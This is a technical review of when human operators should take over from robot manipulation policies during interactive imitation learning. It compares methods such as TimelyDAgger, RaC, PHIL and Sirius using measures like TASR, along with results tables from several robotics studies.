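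To separate the two effects, an experiment would need to compare early and late takeovers, each with and without the recovery rule, and allow the same number of expert actions in every condition. The drawer and Humanoid experiments tested timing alone, but their results conflict, and neither had a person watching for imminent failure.

Operators can also collect recovery data without waiting for a failure. For each recording in *EgoRecovery* (2026), they had to deliberately put the robot into a failed state, check that the failure was valid, steer the robot through the correction and reset the hardware. The training also used demonstrations of people recovering from failures themselves, to cover more kinds of failure. Hu and colleagues object that staged failures may not resemble the errors a policy makes. This is a good reason to collect recoveries while the policy is running, but it does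 not show how long the operator should wait before taking over.

### Rescue data and the first error

Rescue data does not necessarily prevent the first error, so the early side's objection, illustrated by the robot that veers towards a tree, still stands. Zhu and colleagues considered whether late takeovers might help anyway, by acting as noise that makes a policy more robust, but their results suggested otherwise.

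RaC's first rule partly answers this objection. In the tree example, the operator would drive back to the path and then continue along it, so the recording would show both how to get back and how to stay on course. Similarly, an operator who straightens a tilted peg and then aligns it demonstrates the stage that the policy got wrong. This works only if the robot returns to a point before the error began. A late takeover that continues from the error without going back does not show how to do that stage correctly, and neither rule helps once a glass jar has broken.

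RaC's results don't show how much the policies learned to avoid errors. Successful runs contained more recoveries in later rounds, whereas one might expect fewer if training had mainly prevented first errors. The policies may have kept making mistakes and become better at fixing them. Alternatively, later policies may have succeeded in difficult trials that earlier ones would have failed, and these trials required more retries. The share of first attempts that failed in each round would help distinguish these explanations.

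Recovering from an error also takes longer than avoiding it. In the simulated assembly task, RaC's successful runs were longer on average than those of either baseline. The extra time may be acceptable for hanging shirts at home but may cost money on a production line. Some of the extra movement may also serve no purpose. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), policies trained on corrections made after an error performed unnecessary recovery motions more often than policies trained on corrections made beforehand.

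## The case for taking over just before the stage the robot cannot do

An operator can also time a takeover by the stage of the task, without waiting for an error. If earlier trials show that the robot reliably picks up and carries the peg but often fails to align it, the operator can take over as alignment begins. Zhao and colleagues argue for this timing in *TimelyDAgger*. If the operator takes over much earlier, the expert spends actions on things the robot already does well. A much later takeover starts the recording after the robot has gone wrong, so the recording may miss part of the behaviour the robot needs to learn, or contain a lot of correcting the robot's mistakes.

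Most of the data should cover the weak stage because a task made of stages succeeds only if every stage does. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) approximates the success rate of a long task as the product of its stages' success rates. If a robot succeeds at picking up and carrying 98% of the time, at alignment 50% and at pushing 98%, it completes 48% of attempts. Making the two good stages perfect would raise the overall success rate to only 50%, while improving alignment to 90% would raise it to 86%.

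Experiments with human operators support the claim that complete demonstrations waste effort. Mandlekar and colleagues found that takeover data produced better policies than an equal amount of full demonstrations on two tasks, threading and operating a coffee machine. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) reports a similar advantage over an equal number of full demonstrations, even though the full demonstrations were longer. Operators in both studies chose when to take over, so the results don't show where a partial demonstration should begin.

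### How much of the data covers the weak stage

Zhao and colleagues judge a timing rule by the policy it produces from a fixed amount of expert data. Let Q be the rule that decides which attempts get help, T the rule that decides when the expert takes over, and B the expert-action budget. The utility of the timing rule is

- U_B(Q, T) = J(π′)

where π′ is the policy after retraining on the original demonstrations plus B expert actions collected under Q and T, and J is a measure of its performance, here the success rate without help. One timing rule is better than another if it gives a higher utility with the same Q, B, starting policy and training procedure.

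Retraining a policy to test every rule is expensive, so Zhao and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no retraining, the Target-Aligned Supervision Ratio (TASR):

- TASR = expert actions that perform the weak stage correctly / all expert actions kept for training

To calculate it, they mark the weak stage by hand in a successful expert recording and match each new recording to that one in order, allowing for differences in speed. An action counts only if it matches the marked stage and the robot's state is close enough to the reference.

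In their setup, the expert always finishes the attempt. The table applies the measure to the peg example under the same assumption, with a budget of 3,600 expert actions.

| Takeover | Expert steps per attempt | Alignment steps | TASR | Alignment steps within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 600 | 120 | 20% | 720 |
| At step 240, as alignment begins | 360 | 120 | 33% | 1,200 |
| At step 340, with 100 steps of undoing | 460 | 120 | 26% | about 940 |

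The same budget therefore yields two thirds more alignment data when the operator takes over at step 240 than at the start. A late takeover does worse the longer the undoing takes, but its TASR would fall below that of a full demonstration only if the undoing took more than 240 steps. It does much worse if the operator doesn't go back. An operator who completed only the last 20 steps of alignment and then the remaining 240 steps would have a TASR of 8%.

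The takeover at step 250 from the earlier example has a TASR of 32%, nearly as good as a takeover at step 240. When an error shows as soon as the weak stage begins, an operator who reacts to the first deviation makes almost the same recording as one who takes over just before the stage. The recordings differ more when the error takes longer to show.

When the operator hands back control can matter more than when they take over. If the operator returns control once the peg is aligned, TASR rises to 100% for the takeover at step 240 and to 55% for the one at step 340. A larger share of the data therefore covers alignment when the operator takes over late but hands back promptly than when they take over on time but finish the attempt. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates the return by giving control back once the policy's proposed actions again resemble those in successful runs.

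### How TimelyDAgger chooses the moment

In TimelyDAgger, the robot itself asks for help, using a monitor on its VLA model. One part of the model interprets the images and the instruction, another part generates movements, and the monitor reads the numbers passed from the first to the second. Zhao and colleagues chose this point over the images or the actions because an unusual image can appear well before the robot needs help, while an inconsistent action may appear only after the robot has made a mistake.

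The monitor works as follows:

1. It collects these internal features from the original demonstrations and finds their mean μ and the few directions in which they vary most, a technique called principal component analysis.
2. While the robot runs, it takes the current features z, subtracts the mean and removes whatever lies along those directions. The length of the remainder is the score, s = ‖(I − P)(z − μ)‖, where P is the projection onto the main directions. A high score means that the features differ from the demonstrations in an unfamiliar way.
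3. It sets an initial threshold γ from the highest scores reached in a separate set of successful runs. With a 5% tail, for example, about 95 of 100 such runs would stay at or below the threshold.
4. When the score exceeds γ, the expert takes over and finishes the attempt.

A good detector can still ask for help at a poor time, so Zhao and colleagues adjust the threshold after each takeover, using the expert's first few actions. If the expert begins by reversing the robot's last motion, the takeover was probably late, and the threshold goes down. If there is no substantial reversal and the policy would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, the takeover was probably early, and the threshold goes up. In all other cases it stays the same. The update is

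- γ_new = γ · exp(−βy)

where y is +1 for a late takeover, −1 for an early one and 0 otherwise, and β sets the size of the change. With β = 0.1, each adjustment changes the threshold by about 10%. In tests on two tasks, the adjustment improved both TASR and the success of the retrained policy.

A human operator could apply the same check by noticing whether the last few takeovers began with undoing what the robot had done. This would not work with RaC, because Hu and colleagues tell their operators to begin by going back. The rule would treat nearly every intervention as late and keep making the takeover earlier.

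### The fixed-time experiment and the main comparison

Zhao and colleagues tested these ideas on 11 variants of simulated manipulation tasks. They trained each starting policy under narrow conditions and then changed an object's position, pose or identity so that a known part of the task became difficult.

Zhao and colleagues' most direct test of timing is the drawer experiment. The robot has to open a drawer, grasp an object and put it in place, and a change in the object's pose makes grasping the weak stage. Experts took over at one of six fixed steps, with the same budget and training settings for each. The researchers describe a rise from 42% success with immediate takeover to 78% with takeover at step 80, but they do not describe a fall at later steps. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a takeover can come too early, but does not establish that it can come too late.

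The evidence on lateness comes mainly from a comparison of four ways to collect data:

- full demonstrations from the start
- takeovers triggered by a predefined failure rule
- Diff-DAgger, in which the robot asks for help when the policy's training loss on its own actions is high
- TimelyDAgger

All methods had the same expert-action budget. The comparison covered 15 combinations of a task and a VLA model. The table shows four of them and the averages over all 15, with TASR in brackets after each success rate.

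| Task and model | Full demonstrations | Failure rule | Diff-DAgger | TimelyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackCube-Green, π0.5 | 49% (49%) | 29% (24%) | 34% (22%) | 81% (88%) |
| OpenDrawer-Pose, π0.5 | 42% (25%) | 35% (13%) | 51% (29%) | 66% (37%) |
| PickPlane, π0.5 | 0% (27%) | 63% (60%) | 84% (69%) | 81% (72%) |
| StackCube-Green, X-VLA | 58% (55%) | 76% (54%) | 64% (47%) | 67% (54%) |
| Average of all 15 | 49% (37%) | 47% (34%) | 52% (38%) | 70% (53%) |

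TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations, and the last two individual rows show the exceptions. The gap is large, but timing may not explain all of it. The methods also differ in which attempts they select for help, so the comparison varies both Q and T.

The drawer results also suggest that a monitor may not pick the best moment for takeover. TimelyDAgger reached 66% on OpenDrawer-Pose, while takeover at a fixed step 80 reached 78% on what appears to be the same variation, though the budgets may have differed. A fixed step could work well when the weak stage always begins at about the same time.

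TASR predicts success fairly well in these tests. Zhao and colleagues ranked the four methods by TASR and by success in each combination, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The correlation averaged 0.72 and was positive in 14 of the 15 combinations. Much of this agreement comes from TimelyDAgger, which usually ranks first on both measures. When only the other three methods are ranked, the average falls to 0.50. So TASR seems somewhat informative about a dataset's value, but it is a weaker guide when choosing between ordinary methods.

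### Scripted experts and the cable trial

In the simulated tests, a program written for each task took over instead of a person. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the program could complete the task from the states where it took over. The failure rule replaced the human judgement in HG-DAgger.

Using a failure rule as a substitute for human timing probably makes human-timed takeovers look worse than they are, because people often take over before a failure is complete, while the rule waits for it. The rule led to lower success than full demonstrations in 12 of the 15 combinations, but Mandlekar and colleagues found higher success than full demonstrations with takeovers by real operators, as did Hu and colleagues with HG-DAgger-style collection. The large advantage of taking over just before the stage the robot cannot do, compared with the failure rule, is therefore better evidence against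 very late takeovers than against human judgement.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a trial on a physical robot, which had to pick up a cable, pass it from one gripper to the other and insert the connector into a board. They had trained the starting policy with the board in one place, then moved the board to two new positions, which mainly affected the insertion. With equal budgets, TimelyDAgger achieved the highest success rate at both positions, followed by HG-DAgger and then full demonstrations. The full demonstrations used much of the budget on the pickup and handover. In the HG-DAgger recordings, the expert took over late and so had to realign the connector and retry the insertion.

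The ranking of the methods fits the argument, and here HG-DAgger did beat full demonstrations. But the results come from selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials per method, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they selected them.

Other tests on physical robots show less consistent differences between takeover rules, and a rule that produces useful corrections on one task may not do so on another. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) describes a robot that requests help based on a model of task progress, after which the expert finishes the attempt. With this method, success on a task called Put rose from 35% to 45% over two rounds. It reached 50% with ThriftyDAgger, which has the robot ask for help in novel or risky states, but fell to 30% with Diff-DAgger. On a task called Pick, success started at 20% with all three methods and rose to 40% with Reward-DAgger and Diff-DAgger, but only to 25%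 with ThriftyDAgger.

### Why less delay still helped the humanoid

The drawer result does not necessarily conflict with the Humanoid experiment, in which Zhu and colleagues found that less delay produced better policies. An "immediate" takeover in the drawer experiment happens at the start of the attempt, whereas even a low-delay takeover of the humanoid happens after it has begun to deviate.

On the peg timeline, the drawer result corresponds to moving the takeover later, from step 0 towards step 240, and the Humanoid result corresponds to moving it earlier, from step 340 towards step 240. Both favour a takeover near the start of the trouble. However, this is an inference from two very different tasks, and a single experiment showing success rising and then falling as the takeover moved later would be more convincing. Walking also has no obvious sequence of stages, so waiting for the weak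 stage makes little sense for the humanoid.

### Finding the weak stage

Zhao and colleagues knew where the weak stage was because they had created it. An operator has to find it from earlier failures, and the problem may start before the robot visibly fails. Su, Yang and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up an earbud but holds it at an angle that makes it hard to insert. The robot fails during insertion, but it needs to learn a better grasp. An operator who takes over just before insertion would record how to cope with the bad grasp and might never record a good one.

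Su, Yang and colleagues deal with this by extending the weak stage backwards, counting the earlier stage as successful only if it leaves the objects in a suitable position for the next one. People choose the stages after watching the robot fail, and the robot then practises them by trial and error, with a reward for each stage. Success on the complete task rose from 32% to 61% on a two-armed robot and from 50% to 95% on a one-armed robot. Nobody corrected the robot's actions during this practice, so the results support concentrating on weak stages but do not support any particular takeover time.

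Rewinding could reduce the need to foresee the problem. At 20 steps per second, the five-second buffer in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* would let an operator who stopped the robot at step 340 in the peg example return it to its position at step 240, but the peg would still be tilted.

### What a well-timed takeover leaves out

If the operator always takes over just before the stage the robot cannot do, the recordings of that stage start from states the robot reaches on its own. A human demonstration of the whole task might not cover those states. But the recordings, like clean demonstrations, contain few of the errors the robot will make within the stage.

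TASR cannot detect this weakness, because an action doesn't count if the robot is too far from the reference. The recovery segments that Hu and colleagues deliberately collect would therefore lower the score, even if they made the policy more robust. A dataset with no examples of recovery could have a TASR of 100%.

Some recovery data does seem wasteful, or even harmful. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang and colleagues counted 214 unnecessary recovery motions in 120 successful runs by policies cloned from reactive corrections, compared with 21 in 120 successful runs by policies cloned from corrections made in advance. The count leaves out failed runs and recoveries that the robot needed, so it measures the drawbacks of recovery data but not its benefits.

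Taking over at a fixed stage also interrupts attempts that would have succeeded. If the robot aligns the peg correctly half the time, half of the takeovers before alignment are not needed to prevent a failure. They still produce data on a stage the robot needs to practise, so they are less wasteful than needless takeovers during carrying. But the operator cannot see whether alignment is improving without occasionally letting the robot try it alone.

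### The missing comparison of instructions

The obvious test would be to give the same operators each instruction in turn, train a policy on each set of recordings and compare the results. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this.

The closest is *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*. For each starting policy, Jiang and colleagues collected five episodes with reactive corrections and five with proactive ones. In the reactive condition, operators watched the robot and took over when an error occurred or seemed likely. In the proactive condition, they wore a headset that displayed the robot's planned motion, and took over before an expected error. Each success rate in the table comes from 25 trials of a policy cloned from one set of corrections and the original demonstrations.

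| Task | Reactive corrections | Proactive corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a banana | 56% | 56% |
| Folding a towel | 48% | 40% |
| Cooking a carrot | 24% | 28% |
| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that proactive collection has no consistent advantage when the policy learns by cloning. The largest difference, on the lemon task, was four trials out of 25. The headset changed what the operators could see as well as when they took over, so the comparison does not isolate timing. The two conditions also had equal numbers of episodes but not of expert actions. The reactive instruction covered errors that seemed likely as well as errors that had happened, so it was not a clear instruction to wait.

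Other studies with human operators do not compare early and late takeovers. All eight participants in *Q-OIL* followed the same instruction, and participants in the user study for *MILE* received no instruction about how often to intervene. Hu and colleagues varied what operators did after taking over, but not when they took over. Zhu and colleagues asked their human drivers to tolerate more error as training went on, but they trained on all the takeovers together.

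In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used the moment a person began physically correcting a robot arm, together with the initial direction of the correction, to infer where the person wanted the arm to go. Timing improved these early guesses but helped little with learning the precise requirements of the task. Their earlier work found that people tend to intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot appears more competent.

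That finding is a reason to assign operators to take over early or late, rather than sorting ordinary takeovers into early and late ones afterwards. If timing depends on how competent the robot looks, the early and late groups will come from different kinds of attempts, and a difference between the resulting policies could be due to the timing or to the attempts. A fair test would also need a third group that takes over at the start of a known weak stage, and all groups would need the same rule for handing back control and the same budget of expert actions. The test would have to record actual takeover times, since operators may not follow the instruction.

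## How the training method changes which corrections help

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, corrections made before an error had no consistent advantage when the policy learned by cloning. Jiang and colleagues also trained policies on the same recordings with a method that learns from both what the operator did and what the operator rejected. With that method, corrections made before the error gave the higher success rate on all four tasks. The training method therefore seems to partly determine whether early or late takeovers produce the better policy.

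Besides providing the human's steering, a takeover indicates that the operator disliked something the robot was doing or about to do, and roughly when. HG-DAgger does not use this information. Methods that do have to assume something about how promptly the operator acted.

### Pairing a rejected plan with its correction

Jiang and colleagues' system, PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), dates from November 2026. Its policies plan 30 actions at a time, or 1.5 seconds of movement, and make a new plan every half second. The operator wears a headset that overlays each plan on the real workspace as a red and a blue trace, one for each gripper tip. If the task is to put a carrot in a pot, the traces might run towards the pot before the gripper has picked up the carrot. The operator then squeezes a trigger to take control of the arm and picks up the carrot.

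The policy keeps planning during the takeover and the headset keeps showing its plans, but the robot doesn't carry them out. Once a plan looks acceptable, the operator releases the trigger and the policy resumes. PHIL counts the plan on display at release as accepted and all earlier plans from the takeover as rejected. It pairs each rejected plan with the 30 actions the robot performed starting when that plan was made. In the peg example, a takeover from step 250 to step 380 would give 12 pairs.

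Each pair compares two courses of action from the same physical state. These comparisons are hard to get on a real robot, because someone would have to let the policy make its mistake, put every object back exactly where it was, and then demonstrate the alternative. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, gave this as a reason for designing a method that works without pairs. PHIL avoids the problem because the robot never executes the rejected plan.

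For training, let ℓ(A) be the policy's ordinary imitation loss on a sequence of actions A, which is low when the policy would readily produce that sequence. For a correction A⁺ and the rejected plan A⁻ from the same state, PHIL calculates

- Δ = ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)
- preference loss = −log σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 when the policy fits both sequences equally well and 0.13 when Δ is 2. Training can reduce it by making the correction more likely or by making the rejected plan less likely, whereas cloning only does the former. PHIL adds this loss to the usual imitation loss on the original demonstrations, so that the policy does not forget them.

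Timing plausibly matters more here than under cloning. If the operator acts before the error, the rejected plan is the one that would have caused it, so the pair contains both the wrong and the right choice at the point where the policy has to choose. If the operator acts after the error, the pair compares two ways of continuing from a state the robot should have avoided. The policy may learn to recover more cleanly, but the plan that led to that state is not among the rejected ones.

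### Reactive, proactive and mixed corrections

Jiang and colleagues trained policies with every combination of timing and training method to separate the effects of the two. These were diffusion policies, which generate a movement by gradually refining random noise. They had learned from only three demonstrations of picking up the banana or ten of each of the other tasks. The mixed datasets contained three of the five reactive episodes and two of the five proactive ones.

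| Training | Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | None | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
| Cloning | Reactive | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Cloning | Proactive | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Cloning | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| Preference | Reactive | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Preference | Proactive | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
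| Preference | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

With only 25 trials per policy, chance strongly affects the measured success rates. At a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so two such policies need to differ by about 28 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the towel and carrot results under preference training differ that much between reactive and proactive corrections.

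The averages over four tasks are steadier. By a rough calculation, proactive corrections outperformed reactive ones by 3 points under cloning (95% interval −10 to 16) and by 23 points under preference training (10 to 36). The difference between these two advantages is 20 points (2 to 38), which is moderate evidence that the training method changes how much early corrections help. The intervals account only for chance variation in the test trials. With five episodes per dataset, a single clumsy or unusually instructive correction could also have shifted the results.

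Under cloning, the mixed data did best on every task, but most of its lead came from the lemon task. On the other three, it beat the better pure dataset by only one or two trials out of 25. Still, the result fits the idea that a policy benefits from examples of both avoiding errors and undoing them. It also suggests that a laboratory that trains on corrections by cloning need not commit to either instruction.

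Preference training on the same mixture produced an average success rate below that of the starting policy. The two kinds of pairs may have conflicted. The preferred action is often to back away after a missed grasp but to approach along a better line just before one, and the gripper may be in nearly the same place both times. A cloned diffusion policy can keep both movements as alternatives, but preference training also makes the policy less likely to repeat whatever the operator rejected. This is a guess, and the table would show the same result if the training run had failed for some other reason.

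#### What the headset changed

Only the proactive operators wore the headset, which also matters for preference training. PHIL treats a plan as rejected when the operator keeps control. An operator who can see the plans will let go soon after an acceptable one appears. The reactive operators could not see them, so they may have kept steering through plans they would have accepted. In the peg example, if an operator kept control for another 100 steps after aligning the peg, PHIL would count about ten good plans for pushing it in as rejected.

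Reactive corrections could therefore have done poorly under preference training because of wrong labels, late timing or both. Jiang and colleagues did not include a third group of operators who wore the headset but waited for a visible error, which would have helped separate the two causes.

The main comparison does not show how much timing, headset and training method each contributed to the difference in success, because all three changed at once. Averaged over all tasks and amounts of demonstration data, success was 44.0% with reactive corrections and cloning, and 70.3% with proactive corrections and preference training. For X-VLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model, the figures were 57.8% and 76.9%. The experiments that varied the three factors separately used only the diffusion policies.

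#### Needless recoveries

The tenfold difference in needless recovery motions between policies cloned from reactive corrections and those cloned from proactive ones is far too large to be chance. The amount of correction data does not explain it, since corrections made up similar shares of the training data in both conditions on three of the four tasks. The exception was the carrot task, which had about 38% more reactive than proactive correction data at the smallest number of demonstrations.

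Needless recoveries became rarer as the number of demonstrations increased. Policies cloned from reactive corrections made 2.3 per successful run with the fewest demonstrations and 1.2 with the most. Proactive corrections led to fewer needless recoveries than reactive ones in every setting, under both cloning and preference training.

The mixed datasets produced the highest success rates under cloning even though they consisted mostly of reactive episodes, so these results do not suggest that recovery data makes a cloned policy fail more often. The measured drawback of the extra motions is wasted time.

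### Better recovery, worse normal performance

The success rates for PHIL come from normal starts, so they don't show whether a policy avoided errors or repaired them. In *FailPoint-X*, published the same month, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured recovery separately. They fine-tuned π0.5 on all 2,520 demonstrations from LIBERO-X, a large collection of simulated tasks. They ran this policy on ten families of those tasks, such as putting a book in a desk caddy, each at up to five levels of difficulty. They kept 629 of its failures, 245 for collecting takeovers and 384 for testing.

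For each failure, an annotator marked an interval from the earliest frame at which it might have begun to the frame by which it had certainly happened. The target length was 10 to 40 frames, at most two seconds. A program picked ten random frames inside each training interval, and the simulator restored the exact scene at each one. The annotator, who was also the only operator, took control there and finished the task, trying again from the same frame after an unsuccessful attempt. Collecting 2,400 successful recoveries took 14 hours of steering, including the unsuccessful attempts.

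The program chose the takeover times, so they did not depend on the operator's alertness or patience. The intervals surround the main failure event, which may not be the first deviation. For the dropped peg, an annotator would probably mark the last second or two before it leaves the gripper, so all ten takeovers would be late.

Li, Yan and colleagues then trained copies of the policy in several ways, giving each the same number of training updates. The table gives recovery on the three easier levels and success from normal starts on all five. The strict time limit is 1.1 times the average length of a demonstration.

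| Further training on | Recovery from failures within 1,200 steps | Success from normal starts within 1,200 steps | Success from normal starts within the strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| Demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Takeovers | 51.9% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Takeovers and demonstrations, half each | 45.3% | 27.5% | 2.7% |
| Takeovers and failed runs, weighted by estimated value | 53.5% | 19.7% | 2.3% |

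Cloning the takeovers raised recovery by 29.4 percentage points over further training on demonstrations (95% interval 16.9 to 44.7). The gain was largest on the 154 failures from which the starting policy never recovered in three tries. On these, the policy trained on takeovers succeeded 46.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% after further training on demonstrations. The gain also varied greatly by task. Recovery rose from 12.5% to 86.1% when the robot had to stand two books upright on a shelf, but did not improve when it had to put a bottle in a rack and close a drawer.

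However, the policy trained on takeovers scored 30.0 points lower than the starting policy when both began from normal starts. It never succeeded in five of the ten task families. A laboratory that tested only recovery would have concluded that this policy was a great improvement.

#### Why the policy got slower

Part of the loss comes more from the operator's slow pace than from the content of the corrections. The operator steered with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that is pushed and twisted, and its settings capped each movement at a quarter of the available range. The original demonstrators used virtual-reality controllers and often moved faster. The retrained policy copied the slower pace. Of its 61 successes from normal starts, 59 took longer than the strict limit, and in 73.5% of all runs it reached 1,200 steps without finishing. Some of those runs may have been slow but correct,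 while others had stalled or gone wrong.

With a limit of 1,200 steps, mixing in demonstrations restored 13.5 of the 30.0 points lost but lowered recovery by 6.7 points. With the strict limit, it restored only 2.3 of 33.2 points. The mixed policy completed more tasks than the one trained on takeovers alone, but it was still slow, and 108 of its 120 successes came after the strict limit. Li, Yan and colleagues had planned to use the strict limit for normal starts and added the longer one after seeing some of the results, so the 13.5-point gain deserves a little caution.

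Learning from late corrections does not always cause this loss. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, cloning reactive corrections together with the original demonstrations raised average success from normal starts from 16% to 37%. Their operators used the same handheld controller for demonstrations and corrections, and returned control to the policy during the attempt. The starting policies were also much weaker, so they had less performance to lose. If normal performance falls after a round of corrections, an engineer should compare the speed of the demonstrations and corrections before attributing the drop to takeover time.

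#### What the experiment leaves open about timing

Li, Yan and colleagues say that they did not test takeover timing. They trained their policy on takeovers from the whole of each interval and have no second dataset of earlier takeovers. Their result supports the claim that corrections near a failure teach recovery, but it does not show whether earlier corrections would have taught it as well or done less harm to normal performance.

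Their recordings would allow a small test of takeover timing. Each training failure has ten takeovers from different frames, so researchers could train one policy on the earlier five and another on the later five. The takeovers within an interval are only about two seconds apart at most, compared with 4.5 seconds between the early and late takeovers in the peg example.

Li, Yan and colleagues also tried to learn from the failed runs. They used an additional network to estimate how much each action improved the chance of success, then sampled actions with higher estimates more often during training. This raised recovery by only 1.5 points over cloning, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.1. Poor estimates may be part of the reason. Actions leading into a failure received an average weight of 5.63, compared with 1.54 for actions from successful recoveries, the reverse of what they had intended.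 Recoveries still supplied 94.7% of the training examples because there were so many more of them. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether a policy can learn from the robot's own mistakes.

### The robot's last actions before a takeover

The recording of a corrected attempt includes what the robot did before the takeover. Cloning this segment would teach the policy to repeat its mistakes, and discarding it, as HG-DAgger does, throws away evidence that something in it was wrong. It is hard to work out which steps were wrong because the operator doesn't mark them.

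#### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer and colleagues start from the assumption that some combinations of state and action are good enough for the operator, who takes over as soon as the robot leaves them. Their method trains a score Q(s, a) for which high values are bad, and the robot always chooses the action with the lowest score. Training tries to satisfy three conditions:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for actions that the operator let pass
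- Q(s, a) > B for the robot's last actions before a takeover
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for the operator's action a and any other action a′

where B is a fixed threshold. HG-DAgger in effect uses only the condition on the operator's own actions.

In tests with a small model car, Spencer and colleagues counted the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. They chose this number mainly because the car planned 15 steps ahead, or about three metres, and they considered the driver's reaction time short by comparison. The method can also mark situations early in the human's correction as bad, for operators who need a while to get the car back to safety, but this was unnecessary in these tests because the driver was skilled.

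On a sharp right turn with a human driver, HG-DAgger needed 223 human-controlled steps to produce a policy that consistently avoided collisions, while Expert Intervention Learning needed 311. But the HG-DAgger policy weaved, and its steering was about 60% jerkier. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to a dataset made up largely of abrupt recoveries. The needless recovery motions that Jiang and colleagues counted in robot arms look like the same problem.

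#### Sirius

A gentler approach is to ignore the suspicious steps without teaching the policy that they were bad. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built a system called Sirius that clones all the data, including the robot's own actions, but gives each type a different weight:

- w = P*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is the share of the data that belongs to type c and P*(c) is the share that the engineers want it to have in training. Human corrections get a share of one half and the robot's last actions before a takeover get zero. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and the robot's other actions fill the rest.

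Suppose a dataset is 30% demonstrations, 10% corrections, 5% pre-takeover actions and 55% other robot actions. Each correction then gets a weight of 5, each demonstration 1, each pre-takeover action 0 and each other robot action about 0.36.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues set the pre-takeover segment to 15 actions because their operator took about two seconds on average to react. When they treated those 15 actions like any other robot actions, the retrained policies did worse on both simulated tasks. Only one person operated the robot in each task, and the researchers note that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk. An operator told to wait will take longer than two seconds to intervene, and most of that delay will be deliberate.

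#### Action preference optimization

Xia, Yang and colleagues go further and train the policy to avoid the actions before a takeover. They label the last 10 robot actions as undesirable and everything else as desirable. For an action a under observation o, they compare the new policy π with the policy π_ref from before the update:

- r = log(π(a | o) / π_ref(a | o))

The value r is positive if the new policy is more likely than the old one to choose the action. Training rewards a high r for desirable actions and a low r for undesirable ones, relative to how far the new policy has drifted from the old one overall. It gives extra weight to desirable actions that the new policy still gets badly wrong and to undesirable ones that it still comes close to.

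The demonstrations on a physical robot ran at 20 actions per second, so 10 actions cover half a second. The method therefore assumes that the operator reacts very quickly, or at least that the half second before the takeover is representative of the mistake. The 15 actions in Sirius cover about two seconds because that robot acted less often. The same number of actions can therefore cover a different length of time when copied from one paper to another.

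On four simulated tasks, with OpenVLA as the starting policy, the method raised average success from 40.5% to 48%. Cloning the corrections gave 39.0% and Sirius-style weighting gave 39.5%, no better than the starting policy. When a physical robot had to fit a square part over a stick, the method raised success from 65% to 85% over 20 trials, while cloning left it at 65%.

They also ran a test that is relevant to the loss Li, Yan and colleagues found. They trained policies on corrections from scenes with changed positions, backgrounds or textures, mixed with an equal number of demonstrations, and then tested them in the original scenes. Average success there fell from 39.3% to 30.7% with cloning and to 28% with Sirius-style weighting, but rose to 45.3% with action preference optimization. Penalising drift from the starting policy may therefore protect normal performance better than only mixing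 in demonstrations. All the methods used the same mixture, but action preference optimization also differs from cloning in its labels and weights, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

#### Labels without a fixed window

Some methods do not fix in advance how many steps to blame. Li, Yan and colleagues describe RePO-VLA, another 2026 method, which imitates the corrective part of an attempt and learns to estimate progress from successful, failed and corrected attempts. If the estimate is accurate, it can identify the step at which progress stopped, however long the operator waited. If it is inaccurate, the errors could resemble the inverted weights in *FailPoint-X*. LfDI, which infers the cost of each step from operators' severity ratings, also does not use a fixed window.

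Predictive Preference Learning, a method developed by Cai and colleagues, applies the operator's preference for the human action to the states that the robot was predicted to reach from the takeover onwards. This suits an operator who acts before an error, because the predicted states then include the risky ones that the takeover prevented. After a late takeover, the first bad states have already occurred, so the forward prediction does not include them. Cai and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on driving and manipulation.

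PHIL takes all its rejected plans from the period of human control, so it also leaves the pre-takeover segment unlabeled. It doesn't need an estimate of the operator's reaction time, but it relies on the operator releasing control promptly.

### A fixed window on the peg timeline

The peg example shows how badly a fixed window can mislabel the robot's actions. The peg starts to tilt at step 240, so the robot's actions are correct before that step and faulty from then on. The table shows the result of treating the last 10 robot actions as bad and all earlier ones as acceptable. It also adds a takeover at step 240, by an operator who expects the alignment to go wrong.

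| Takeover | Steps labelled bad | Correct steps labelled bad | Faulty steps labelled acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 240 | 230–239 | 10 | 0 |
| Step 250 | 240–249 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 340 | 330–339 | 0 | 90 |

The rule is correct for an operator who reacts half a second after the tilt becomes visible. If the operator anticipates the error, the rule marks ten steps of good carrying as bad. If the operator waits, it marks as good 90 steps in which the peg keeps slipping, including the step where the error began.

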